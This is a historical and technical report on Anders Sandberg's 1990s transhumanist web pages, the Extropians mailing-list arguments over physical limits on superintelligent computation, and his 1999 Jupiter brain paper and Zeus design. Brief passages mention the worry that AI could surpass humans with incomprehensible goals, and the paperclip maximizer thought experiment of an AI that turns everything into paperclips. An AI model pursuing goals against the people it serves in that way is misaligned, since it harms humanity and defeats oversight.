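# Anders Sandberg's Extropian-era writing and "Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains"

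## Sandberg, the Extropians and his 1990s web pages

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish researcher and futurist. In the 1990s he was training in Stockholm as a computational neuroscientist, someone who studies the brain by building mathematical and software models of it. His doctoral work used neural networks to model human memory. He was also a transhumanist, meaning he thought people could and should use technology to get past the limits of the human body and mind, including aging and death.

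Sandberg posted much of his transhumanist writing from the 1990s to an email list or his own web pages. In December 1999 he published *The physics of information processing superobjects*, subtitled "daily life among the Jupiter brains", on what physics would allow a computer the size of a planet or a star to do. The paper came out of a community that already shared a vocabulary, which Sandberg had done much to write down. He later returned to several of the same questions at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

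### The Extropians list

These people called themselves Extropians. Max More, a British philosopher, first published the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell in 1990. The institute's email list followed in 1991, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. Perry Metzger started the list, as More (2001) confirmed in a post titled *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*. More remembered him as an incredibly prolific poster who eventually quit abruptly. "Extropy" was meant as a counterpart to entropy. The Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy* defines it as a system's "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement", and warns that the word is a metaphor and that no such force exists.

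Traffic on the list varied widely. Timothy May, who helped start the Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, was an early and very active Extropian. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996) he recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians posted more than the Cypherpunks. The managers tried ratings for posters and quotas on messages, but May thought these measures were worse than the noise. He and Metzger had left by early 1994. That June, James Wilson forwarded the list's weekly report to the Cypherpunks as *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994). It showed 24 messages from 21 people. By January 1996 May had heard from others that the list was down to less than one message a day, but he was no longer on it himself.

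The *Extropians* list had recovered by about August 2000, when its archive index shows 1,633 messages, or more than fifty a day. The surviving archive of the old list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors. Wei Dai, who keeps a public mirror, noted in a comment under Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* that the archive starts only in 1996. The first five years are missing, which matters for tracing the origin of the phrase "Jupiter brain".

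Members tended to be libertarian as well as optimistic about technology. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, lists as members the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, three people often suspected of inventing Bitcoin. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes Sandberg, More, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More as "very active and very influential" participants around 2000. Its writer is an avowed transhumanist, so some of this praise comes from affection.

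Judging by their subject lines from August 2000, the Extropians argued about genetically modified crops, copyright, gun laws, growth hormones, human cloning and whether tofu is safe. Some subject lines are closer to the topic of this report ("First step toward uploading?", "Paths to nanotech"), but none mentions a Jupiter brain. Planet-sized computers were one of dozens of interests that came and went.

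### The ideas a newcomer had to learn

To follow an argument about giant computers on this list, a reader needed four ideas that the regulars no longer stopped to explain.

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human mind. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement of why such a mind might arrive suddenly. Good argued in 1965 that if a machine could beat every human at every intellectual task, it could also design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual task. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction author, predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Bostrom reported that transhumanists disagreed about whether anything so abrupt would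 happen.

Uploading is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Bostrom (1998), a draft explanation posted to the list, described scanning the brain's synaptic structure and then running the same computations on a machine. Researchers now usually call this "whole brain emulation". The idea assumes, as Sandberg spelled out in his own definition, that a computer running the right program would really have a mind. If so, a person could be copied, and each copy would need hardware to run on. Much of the list members' interest in computing power came from this need for hardware.

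Transhumanists expected the hardware to come from molecular nanotechnology, which K. Eric Drexler introduced to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). They used "nanotechnology" more narrowly than venture capitalists, who apply it to anything very small. As Yudkowsky (2001) explained in *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, they meant machines that position reacting molecules precisely and so build large objects, including copies of themselves, to an atomic plan. Their favorite building material was diamondoid, stiff carbon structures resembling diamond.

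Yudkowsky also estimated the speed of a one-kilogram computer made this way, with sliding rods in place of transistors. It would have 10^12 processors, each running a billion instructions a second, for a total of 10^21 instructions a second (his own total is ten times too high). He considered the design primitive. Jupiter has a mass of about 2 × 10^27 kilograms, which helps explain why people became interested in turning it into a computer.

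Running all this takes energy, and the usual proposed source was a Dyson sphere, a shell built around a star to catch its light. Sandberg's glossary entry separates two versions. Freeman Dyson, the physicist who proposed the idea, meant a swarm of independent collectors on separate orbits. Later writers imagined a single rigid shell, and Sandberg listed its problems. The star's pull on a uniform shell cancels out, so nothing would draw the shell back if it started to drift, and it would eventually hit the star. It would also need extraordinarily strong materials, and anyone standing on the inside would feel no gravity from the shell.

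### The Transhuman Page

Newcomers could look all this up on Sandberg's web site, the Transhuman Page, now archived at aleph.se/Trans. It consisted mostly of annotated links, which he sorted into "spheres": an individual one for topics such as memory and smart drugs, a technological one, and a global one that included artificial intelligence. A cultural section covered science fiction and included his review of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. A typical page opens with a short introduction by Sandberg, followed by links under subject headings, then books, related pages and newsgroups.

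His comments are often more skeptical than one might expect from an enthusiast. He told readers of the Transhuman Page's *Intelligence Amplification* that most smart drugs were much weaker than their marketing suggested. He complained of "too much dramatic claims and handwaving" about machines said to tune the brain with light and sound, but conceded that they merited more research. He also noted that one supplier's catalogue ranged from serious brain-recording equipment to "Positive Energy Pet Tags".

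He was less sure about artificial intelligence. In *Intelligent and Distributed Systems* he asked whether it would be acceptable to create a being that gladly works for its owner's benefit rather than its own. He also mentioned the worry that AI might surpass humans and acquire goals they could not comprehend. He attributed this worry partly to "ordinary mammalian worries about competitors and xenophobia", but wrote that the question of how to deal with truly nonhuman intelligence was still unexplored.

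Two entries on *The Technological Sphere*, the contents page of the technological part, nearly describe the subject of the 1999 paper. Under "Advanced Computing" Sandberg wrote that practically every transhuman technology would need tremendous processing power, and asked how to get it. Under "Megascale Engineering" he asked how large a structure anyone could build. The page is undated, and others in the collection are dated March 2000, three months after the paper came out, so he could have written the paper to answer these questions or written the questions after the paper.

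The glossary is the part that other people reused most visibly. Sandberg headed it *Word Page*, but others cite it as his Transhuman Terminology. It has one page for each letter. Of the 18 entries under D, 12 end with a credit in brackets, usually a name and often a year, and none of these credits is to Sandberg. He was collecting the list's slang and its borrowings from science fiction, and recording where they came from. "Disasterbation", credited to David Krieger in 1993, means idly fantasizing about catastrophes without asking how likely they are or how to prevent them. A "dividual" is "a copy of a personality surviving in more than one body". The P page includes the prisoner's dilemma with its payoff table, and also "pink goo", a joke name for humans who want only to fill the cosmos with more humans.

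Sandberg also used his dictionary in conversation. In November 1997, a newcomer asked whether uplifting was the same as uploading. Uplifting is raising an animal species to human-like intelligence, as in David Brin's novels. Sandberg (1997) replied in *Re: Uplifting isn't Uploading, right?* by pasting in both entries "from my transhuman dictionary". The newcomer had also wondered, half joking, whether God might decide things had gone too far and announce closing time. Sandberg answered that in that case "we'll start our own shop next door with competitive prices".

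IAmTranshuman's *Anders Sandberg*, a biography from his Oxford years, calls these early pages "perhaps" his most important contribution to transhumanism, because they were a hub for people discovering the subject in the 1990s. This is plausible, since there were few transhumanist sites. An old web directory preserved at Old'aVista lists "Anders Transhuman Page" alongside the Extropy Institute's site and the movement's FAQ. In December 2001, when members were drafting definitions for the Extropy Institute, Yudkowsky asked whether there was a reason it couldn't borrow Sandberg's. Neither the directory nor Yudkowsky's question shows how many people discovered transhumanism through his pages, and the biography gives no figures.

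The evidence is firmer for one case of reuse. Orion's Arm, a collaborative science fiction project set thousands of years in the future, has an online encyclopedia of its invented civilizations. Its entry on the Bekenstein bound, the upper limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, credits the text to Sandberg's glossary. So does the entry for "neuron star", a neutron star used as a computer, which the glossary had taken from the writer Damien Broderick.

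A third entry defines "compuform" as turning matter into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as well as its physics allows. Orion's Arm traces the word through Sandberg's glossary to the novelist Charlie Stross. Sandberg co-founded Orion's Arm and wrote for it, so this is partly an author reusing his own notes. The project also has a class of giant thinking machines named "Intelligent SuperObjects", which sounds a lot like the "information processing superobjects" of the 1999 paper. M. Alan Kazlev wrote that entry, and its credit line does not mention the paper. The name probably comes from the paper, but nobody has documented the connection.

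### Aleph and the Transhumanist FAQ

Sandberg also helped lead Aleph, the Swedish transhumanist association. Sandberg (1999) wrote in *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?* that it began as a mailing list run by Felix Ungman. People heard of it from friends, through the Swedish young scientists' association or online. In 1996 the members turned it into a formal nonprofit, and Sandberg chaired it until 2000. It held social meetings, courses and seminars, and organized a TransVision conference. Volunteers did nearly everything, which he wrote "keeps costs down but makes progress slow". By September 1999 the members were splitting off the Aleph name for a small for-profit think tank, where they hoped to earn money by writing and teaching.

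Aleph also produced a handbook in Swedish, partly translated and partly original. Christian Weisgerber, a German member of the Extropians list, called Aleph the most advanced national transhumanist association in Europe. Sandberg replied in *Re: Spreading Transhumanism* (1999) that it had faced no competition so far. He named the World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, as one of its new rivals. IAmTranshuman lists him as a co-founder of that association too.

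Sandberg had a smaller part in the Transhumanist FAQ, the movement's standard introduction. The document originated in the mid-1990s and took formal shape in 1998, when Bostrom was posting draft sections to the Extropians list for comment. The history attached to Humanity+'s *Transhumanist FAQ* thanks Sandberg, Greg Burch and David Pearce for "extensive editorial comments", and also includes Sandberg in a long list of people who supplied ideas, criticisms or sentences. Aleph's members contributed to the later versions. The title page of the 2003 edition names only Bostrom, so Sandberg is better described as an editor of the FAQ than as an author.

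### Where "Jupiter brain" came from

On the list, a Jupiter brain was a computer roughly the size of a planet, usually imagined as running one or more software minds. In August 1999 a member, Anthony Garcia, asked where the phrase "Jupiter-sized brain" came from. He remembered first seeing Metzger use it. In *Re: Meme trace*, Sandberg (1999) thought it originated with Keith Henson, a veteran space-colonization advocate, who had talked of turning the whole planet into computers and filling them with copies of himself. Sandberg joked that nine people in ten would one day be Keith. He guessed that the older idea of a planet-sized mind came from Olaf Stapledon, the British philosopher and novelist of the 1930s, who "was first with a lot of things".

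Both attributions are hedged, one with "I think" and the other with "I guess". The two recollections don't really conflict, since Henson could have had the idea and Metzger the phrase. The glossary offers some independent support for Henson having had the idea. Its example for "dividual", credited to Mark Plus in 1992, is that Henson wished to become many copies "so that he-plural can explore the galaxy in parallel", though it doesn't mention the planet.

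Metzger's half is harder to check. He had left the list by early 1994, before the surviving archive begins, but a glossary entry credits him with a coinage from 1997, so he may have come back for a while. Memory is not much help with this sort of question either. When Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated in January 2026, each said he might have come up with the paperclip maximizer, the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

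By May 1999 the phrase "Jupiter brain" was common enough for a member, Emlyn O'Regan, to say he was "a bit worried about all this talk of Jupiter sized brains". Billy Brown answered that a shell of degenerate matter, the crushed matter of dead stars, wrapped around a white dwarf would perform much better in far less space. Yudkowsky (1999) then insisted on magnetic monopoles, particles that no one has ever observed. The three were mostly joking, but Robert Bradbury was serious when he declared that July, in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), that the Jupiter brain was already obsolete because a solid body that size could not use all of a star's power without melting.

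## The mailing-list arguments about what physics forbids

Bradbury's complaint about melting came late in a years-long argument on the list about whether physics sets any limit that a superintelligence couldn't get round. In November 1996 Sandberg argued that nothing can grow exponentially forever. A civilization cannot expand faster than light, and the Bekenstein bound seems to cap the information inside any given volume, so in the long run growth can only keep pace with the reachable volume, which increases as the cube of time. Six days later he explained that he had wanted to show there were ways round the bound that needed no unknown physics. One was to let the energy in a region rise without limit, as it might if the universe ended by collapsing.

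### The 1997 challenge

The longest exchange began on 12 October 1997, when Ramez Naam, then at Microsoft, objected to the word "singularity". Naam pointed out in the opening message, which Dan Clemmensen quoted in his reply, that the best current models of the world show bounded growth, or at most exponential growth. He asked what a plateau after the singularity might look like under the strictest known constraints. He suggested that Planck's constant limits how finely anyone can build, and that the speed of light limits how fast a superintelligence can expand and how fast signals can cross its "brain". He also suspected that molecular assemblers would be chaotic, so that tiny variations would ruin whatever they built.

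The chaos argument fared worst. Sandberg thought the published assembler designs looked rigid, and Clark (1997), in *Constraints on the Singularity*, pointed out that a protein folds into the same intricate shape every time. Clemmensen accepted the light-speed limit but thought it would matter only far beyond the singularity, and he advised putting Naam's hardest questions to a superintelligence.

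Sandberg disliked that sort of answer. He wrote that appealing to "unknown, unknowable future beings" was no way to make projections, "except by me, since I'm guided by the Omega Point" (a godlike intelligence that the physicist Frank Tipler placed at the end of time). If Vinge was right, Sandberg expected growth to keep getting steeper until it hit the limits of physics, then suddenly go flat. In the same message he mentioned his "ever-unfinished paper about jupiter brains", which was already online and was probably an early version of the paper he published in December 1999.

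Yudkowsky rejected all attempts to constrain "the Powers", Vinge's name for superintelligences. He wrote that anyone who wanted to place a constraint on them "must first place it on me", and that he would shoot it down. Sandberg accepted on the condition that Yudkowsky use known physics, or likely extrapolations from it that he marked as such. Otherwise Yudkowsky could always win with "unobtainium, angels sent by the Omega Point or the pink unicorn force".

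### Negative matter, endless digits and time travel

Naam had asked how much computing power could fit in a given volume before the matter collapsed into a black hole. Yudkowsky proposed mixing ordinary matter with negative matter, which would have negative mass, so that the total mass could be zero however much hardware the volume held.

Sandberg replied that negative matter would need to have negative energy, or it wouldn't get around the Bekenstein bound. But if negative-energy states existed, empty space could lower its energy by turning into them, so the vacuum would decay. He added that general relativity appears to rule out negative energy densities through its "energy conditions", except in the Casimir effect. This second argument is weaker, because physicists assume the energy conditions rather than derive them from the theory's equations.

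Yudkowsky based his reply on the exception, the Casimir effect, a small force that draws two closely spaced plates together. Clark had explained that some wavelengths don't fit between the plates, so the gap holds less energy than the vacuum outside, and that experimenters had recently measured the force. "One flaw, no law", Yudkowsky answered: "do your computing between two charged plates!" The effect shows that negative energy density is possible, but it doesn't give him the computer he wanted. The plates' mass contributes far more energy than the gap lacks, so the total is still positive.

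Yudkowsky did worse on Naam's next question, about the computing power of the whole universe. He answered "Infinite". He claimed that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can accurately simulate certain physical processes. He added that even if one could, physics uses real numbers, which have endless digits, and a clever being might exploit them to do unlimited computation in a fixed time. Sandberg asked him to name the processes, and noted that quantum mechanics seems to prevent anyone from using numbers of arbitrary precision. Yudkowsky remembered something in a book by Roger Penrose but couldn't find it.

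Naam thought that anyone who tried to use the endless digits would hit the Planck scale and end up with a quantum computer, which is extremely powerful for some problems but not infinitely so. Clark explained that there is a smallest useful scale because resolving finer detail takes light of shorter wavelength, which carries more energy, and at around 10^-33 centimeters that energy would form a tiny black hole. Yudkowsky had also suggested reading answers off the boundary of a fractal. Clark objected that each run of such a machine gives only one point, and infinitely many fractals pass through any finite set of points. Identifying the right fractal would take infinitely many runs, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need the fractal.

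The last dispute was over how quickly a superintelligence could fill the galaxy. Yudkowsky said it could fill the universe in zero time "and finish before they started", because general relativity makes the speed of light arbitrary. Sandberg pointed out that the speed of light is constant locally. He conceded that some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past. The Gödel universe, a model in which all matter rotates, is one. But he saw no reason to think we live in such a universe. If ours is close to the standard expanding model, travelling around it takes some minimum time.

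Yudkowsky replied with a list that included wormholes, tachyons and Tipler cylinders, and concluded that the limits on speed "leak like a sieve". A Tipler cylinder is an extremely dense rotating cylinder that a traveler could circle to reach the past. He argued that since relativity permits it, physics "explicitly permits computers that operate at infinite speeds".

### What a loophole proves

In his second message, Yudkowsky asked for one limit that is "mathematically unbreakable under the currently known laws of physics", without claiming that any of the ideas above would work. He reasoned that if known physics allowed a single exception, the limit was only practical, and a superintelligence might find a way past it. He put the burden of proof on the people he called Constraintarians, because earlier claims about what technology could never do had so often been wrong.

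This logic is sound. If the equations of relativity have a solution with time travel, the equations alone don't forbid time travel. But the solution may describe a universe unlike ours or an object that nobody could build. Tipler's cylinder, for example, is infinitely long. The test also doesn't distinguish a loophole with an even chance of working from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, and someone estimating what a planet-sized computer could do needs to know which it is. The burden of proof doesn't help with that estimate either. If the evidence favors a limit, the best estimate includes it, even if nobody has proved it unbreakable.

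Naam complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since Naam had said from the start that future beings might see past these limits. He called it "sticking your head in the sand" to keep answering that someone smarter will figure everything out. He had already rephrased his question in terms of bottlenecks, arguing that technology advances quickly until it reaches the edge of current theory, then slows until somebody finds a better one, so it is worth knowing which edges are close.

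Sandberg similarly told Naam that with sufficiently advanced hypothetical technology "and a lot of handwaving", one can probably get round any law of nature, but then there is little left to say about it. He took the same approach more than twenty years later in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021), which argued for finite limits on growth and value "unless our current understanding of physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways".

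### Relativity and the infinitely fast computer

Yudkowsky's argument from relativity has another gap, because relativity is only part of known physics. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) examine how quantum effects change relativistic speed-ups. They define the "time advantage" as the computer's running time divided by its user's waiting time. In some spacetimes, general relativity alone makes this ratio infinite. The user could then learn whether any given program ever halts, which no ordinary computer can determine in general.

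The simplest scheme uses the twin paradox, in which the twin who accelerates ages less. The user flies off and returns while the computer stays behind and works. But an accelerating observer feels warm radiation, known as the Unruh effect, and greater acceleration makes it hotter. In units where the constants of nature equal one, a user who can survive a temperature T and waits for a time τ gets at most

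ln(time advantage) ≤ πTτ

So the speed-up can grow exponentially with the wait, but it is always finite. The limit is still very generous, since a user who can stand room temperature could multiply the speed-up by e (about 2.7) some 10^14 times every second. This would require an acceleration nearly 10^22 times Earth's gravity, which would be a bigger problem for the user than the temperature.

In anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with a negative cosmological constant, the computer has infinite time to run while the user waits a finite time. But the computer sits in faint warm radiation, and given infinite time it will almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it.

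In one scheme, the user dives into a rotating black hole and receives the results of the computer's entire future on the way down. The black hole must never evaporate. A surrounding bath of heat could prevent evaporation, but would eventually destroy the computer. A single dive can still beat the general limit by any finite amount. Borsten and Kim keep the limit as a long-run average by using a conjecture from quantum gravity, which implies that the user burns up at the inner horizon and can't repeat the dive.

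These results undercut Yudkowsky's inference from "relativity permits it" to "physics permits it", at least for the cases they cover, which don't include Tipler cylinders. Some of the results also depend on unproved conjectures. Borsten and Kim also exclude a user made purely of information, who could travel as a signal at the speed of light and experience no time. Such a user is more or less an upload, so the exception applies to the beings the Extropians had in mind.

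### Denser matter and folded space

By 1999 the list was arguing about particular designs. In the May exchange about degenerate matter, Yudkowsky took his figures from an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Matter built from magnetic monopoles would be 10^25 times as dense as water, so a thimbleful would weigh as much as the Moon. Yudkowsky reckoned that Jupiter would be about a meter wide if it were made of this matter, and that a brain the size of Jupiter would collapse into a black hole. The meter-wide Jupiter would also collapse, because Jupiter's mass forms a black hole once it fits within a radius of about 2.8 meters.

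Yudkowsky ended with fifteen questions "for Thought and Study", and Billy Brown tried to answer them. Brown measured computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and used Moravec's estimate of 10^8 MIPS for a human brain.

| | Nanotech Jupiter brain | Degenerate-matter shell on a neutron star |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 km across, a tenth of it computers | 10 km across, 10 m thick |
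| Computing power | about 10^43 MIPS | about 10^45 MIPS |
| Signal delay | under 10 seconds | under 1 millisecond |

The denser machine has a hundred times the computing power and about one ten-thousandth of the delay. Both estimates assume that the hardware can run at full speed. When Brown came to the question of heat, he wrote "Urk", guessed that it would be measured in multiples of the Sun's output, and asked whether anyone else had an estimate.

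In June Yudkowsky (1999), in *TECH*, proposed a new way round the black-hole limit. The physicist Chris Van Den Broeck had described a warp drive with a pocket of space that is large inside and microscopic outside. Yudkowsky suggested putting Jupiter brains in such pockets, linking them into a larger brain, folding that up in turn and so on. He called it the Fractal Tardis Brain, after the *Doctor Who* time machine that is bigger on the inside. He also wanted to gloat over whoever had defended fundamental limits in a "Singularity Colloquium" the year before, probably the September 1998 debate that Hanson edited as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

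Hanson had read the warp-drive paper the day before. Van Den Broeck had modeled the 200-meter-wide pocket as empty. The pocket needed a few grams of negative mass, so Hanson doubted it could hold much more than a few grams of anything and suspected a heavier load would collapse into a black hole. The opening was also so small that hardly any data could pass through.

Sandberg called the warp drive a "designer metric", meaning that someone had chosen the shape of spacetime first, without showing that any possible arrangement of fields would produce it. Even if it worked, energy would still have to get into the pocket and heat would have to get out. He wrote that heat had been "a major limiting factor in most of my jupiter brain designs", and the pockets made the problem worse.

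Hal Finney questioned the optimism more generally, pointing out that science had found more limits as it advanced and that nobody before the twentieth century would have suspected the speed of light or the uncertainty principle. Yudkowsky fell back on his 1997 test, which held that once somebody has published a loophole, a limit is only practical, "and we know what happens to those". Hanson and Sandberg handled loopholes better, by working out how much computation each one would allow.

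### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury's July post began with heat, which Brown had left open. A simple calculation supports his claim that a Jupiter brain would melt. Jupiter has about a hundredth of the Sun's surface area, so to radiate the Sun's whole output it would have to be about three times as hot as the Sun's surface. That is roughly 18,000 K, too hot for any solid to survive. Bradbury added that a solid machine would need cooling fluid pumped through its interior. Over such distances, friction would waste most of the energy.

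Bradbury's alternative was the Matrioshka brain, which he named after Russian nesting dolls because, he said, an idea needs a cool name to become popular. He described layers of computers around a star, each powered by the waste heat of the warmer layer inside it. The layers would use different materials to suit their temperatures. They would send most messages inward, where the paths are shorter, and their heat outward. He estimated that the whole structure would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking capacity of all humanity. Later that year, in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) specified that each layer should orbit as close to the star as it can without melting, to keep delays short.

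Bradbury said that this design might use 80 to 90% of the star's energy, against about 30% for a single shell, but his post doesn't derive either figure. Thermodynamics alone doesn't explain the gap, because the theoretical limit for a single shell at 300 K around the Sun is already about 95%. That limit depends on the temperatures of the star and of the surface that finally radiates the heat away. The advantage of nesting must therefore come from what real materials can do at each temperature, which he would have had to work out layer by layer. That December he described his paper on the design as "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation.

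He also considered nested layers of small Jupiter brains. Delays within each brain would be shorter, but every brain would heat its neighbors, and at some point the shielding and cooling required would cancel the gain.

Bradbury conceded that a Jupiter brain might give the quickest answer to a limited set of problems, and would work well if a solar system had only a few. Light crosses Jupiter in about half a second, but takes more than sixteen minutes to cross a shell the size of Earth's orbit. The Matrioshka brain was meant for the largest problems, where total capacity matters more than delay.

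## The 1999 paper: limits on giant computers and the Zeus design

The paper that Sandberg had called "ever-unfinished" in 1997 came out in the last days of 1999. Hanson announced it on 28 December in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999), which included the abstract. The paper's thesis is that physics limits information processing, and therefore limits what forms intelligent beings and their civilizations can take. According to *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021), Sandberg held that these limits apply to intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology".

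This avoids much of the 1997 quarrel, since calculating how long light takes to cross a superintelligence doesn't require guessing what it wants. The word "technology" is a slight overstatement, though, because many of the paper's numbers depend on the building material. The speed of light is the same for every builder, but a better material than diamondoid would change those numbers.

The *Journal of Transhumanism* started in March 1998. Sandberg told the list in April 2000 that the journal's purpose was "academically respectable transhumanism", with peer review and correct citations, although he called it "a laughing, sparkling festival of jokes" next to most scientific journals. Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for work on quantum computing, wrote in 2022 that he had been an enthusiastic referee for Sandberg's paper. The journal was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*,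 and its 2003 contents list shows the paper as the only article in volume 5.

### Storage density and speed

Sandberg started from four constraints: how densely matter can store and process information, how fast it can switch states, how long signals take to travel, and how much energy the system needs. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of course notes that credits its list of limits to his paper, gives about 10^21 bits per cubic centimeter for diamondoid. Matter as dense as a white dwarf could hold 10^30, and neutron-star matter 10^40.

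Some of these figures are more reliable than others. A cubic centimeter of diamond contains about 1.8 × 10^23 atoms, so the diamondoid figure allows nearly 200 atoms per bit, a modest requirement for a technology that places atoms one by one. White dwarf matter at a ton per cubic centimeter would need to store one or two bits on every proton and neutron. Ordinary nuclear matter has only about 10^38 protons and neutrons per cubic centimeter, so 10^40 bits would mean around 70 on each. In the notes, that last figure also covers quark-gluon plasmas and "weird" condensates, and it is best read as a guess.

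All three lie far below the Bekenstein bound, which had taken up so much of the list's attention. For a sphere of radius R containing total energy E, the bound on the information I in bits is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy equivalent of the matter's mass. Information means distinguishable quantum states, as Sandberg put it in the glossary entry that Orion's Arm reuses. Quantum uncertainty relations limit how many of these states a region of given size and energy can have. The limit is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per meter of radius. For a cubic centimeter of diamond, that is more than 10^38 bits, over 10^17 times what Sandberg expected diamondoid to store. A computer made of ordinary matter would run out of atoms for storing bits long before it reached the bound.

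A computer's maximum speed depends on its energy. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, posted in August 1999, uses Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to change into a state fully distinguishable from its current one. For one electronvolt, a typical energy for chemistry, this comes to 10^-15 seconds. The course notes give the same figure for molecular devices, which can't go much faster without using enough energy to break their own bonds. Devices made of nuclear matter could take steps of 10^-24 seconds. The notes put the lower limit at the Planck time, about 10^-43 seconds, where physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity to say anything.

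### Why a giant computer cannot act in step

Faster parts make signal delay worse. If a processor speeds up a thousandfold and light doesn't, the processor gets through a thousand times as many steps while it waits for an answer. Sandberg's measure of this is the coherence ratio:

S = size / (step time × signal speed)

In the notes, a human brain has a size of 10 centimeters, a step of one millisecond and nerve signals that travel at 100 meters per second. A signal travels 10 centimeters in one step, so S = 1 and the whole brain can stay roughly synchronized. For a diamondoid sphere 18,000 kilometers across, with steps of 10^-15 seconds and signals at the speed of light, a signal travels 0.3 micrometers in one step, so S is about 6 × 10^13.

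The table adds two cases with illustrative sizes: a shell as wide as Earth's orbit and a ball of neutron matter about the size of a neutron star.

| System | Size | Step time | Signal speed | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 10^-3 s | 100 m/s | 1 |
| Diamondoid sphere | 18,000 km | 10^-15 s | light | 6 × 10^13 |
| Shell around a star | 300 million km | 10^-15 s | light | 10^18 |
| Ball of neutron matter | 20 km | 10^-24 s | light | 7 × 10^19 |

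The neutron-matter computer has the longest communication delay relative to its processing speed, even though light crosses it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Its parts are a billion times faster than molecular ones, but it is only 900 times smaller than the diamondoid sphere. Billy Brown's comparison from May 1999 counted the shorter delay as a plain advantage for dense matter. The shorter delay does help a user waiting outside, but the processors can perform more operations while a signal crosses the computer than those in the diamondoid sphere can.

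There are only a few ways to deal with a high S. One is to run the machine more slowly. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated that a planet-sized machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometers could keep all its parts in step only at about 25 cycles a second, slower than a neuron. Another way is to keep the machine small, but with steps of 10^-15 seconds, its radius would have to be about 0.1 micrometers, smaller than a bacterium.

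The remaining option is to give up synchronized operation across the whole machine. A processor in the diamondoid sphere that needed data from the far side would sit idle for more than 10^14 steps waiting for the reply. To avoid this, the machine has to do nearly all of its work with nearby data. Small clusters of processors would stay synchronized internally and pass results to their neighbors less often. Groups of clusters would exchange summaries less often still, and so on up to the whole planet, which could reach a joint result only a few times a second.

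Because of the speed of light, any large computer must therefore be a modular hierarchy to run at full speed. Such a machine is very well suited to problems that split into nearly independent pieces, but a long calculation in which every step needs the previous step's result gains almost nothing from the extra size. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on possible computing structures around black holes, still treats latency as a basic physical constraint and also favors hierarchies or hub-based networks.

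### Energy and erasing bits

The fourth limit is energy, and here Landauer's principle sets a minimum price. Erasing one bit at temperature T costs at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, which sounds negligible. But if a cubic centimeter of diamondoid erased all its 10^21 bits at every step of 10^-15 seconds, it would give off some 3 × 10^15 watts. That is more than a hundred times humanity's present power use, from something the size of a sugar cube.

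The principle applies only to erasure. Lloyd explains that physicists once suspected that every logical operation required kT ln 2 of energy, until Rolf Landauer corrected this. Under the laws of motion, two different states never become one, so when a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere. The computer may only move it to another bit, but if the information goes into the random motion of molecules, the computer has produced heat.

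An ordinary AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate avoids this. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original state. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that gates of this kind can carry out any computation. His machine computes its answer, copies it, and then runs backward to undo the intermediate results instead of erasing them.

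Sandberg recommended reversible computing for this reason. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* calls it a theoretical form of quantum computing, which is misleading, since Lloyd mentions that engineers had already built ordinary electronic circuits on reversible principles and measured lower energy losses. A reversible computer still uses some energy because every computer makes errors, and correcting an error means erasing the record of it, which dissipates kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

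### Zeus

In an appendix, Sandberg combined these limits in a design he named Zeus, a sphere of nearly solid diamondoid with a radius of 9,000 kilometers, almost one and a half times Earth's, and a mass of 1.8 Earths. Quantum dot circuits, which use tiny structures to confine single electrons, would do the processing, and molecules would store the data. A shield around the sphere would keep out radiation and carry the radiators that release heat into space. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* puts the fusion reactors outside the shield, presumably to keep their radiation away from the circuits. The builders would get their carbon from the cores of gas giants or from material stripped off a star.

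The article is careless in places and several times calls Sandberg "Sanders", but its numbers are consistent. A ball of solid diamond with that radius would weigh almost exactly 1.8 Earth masses.

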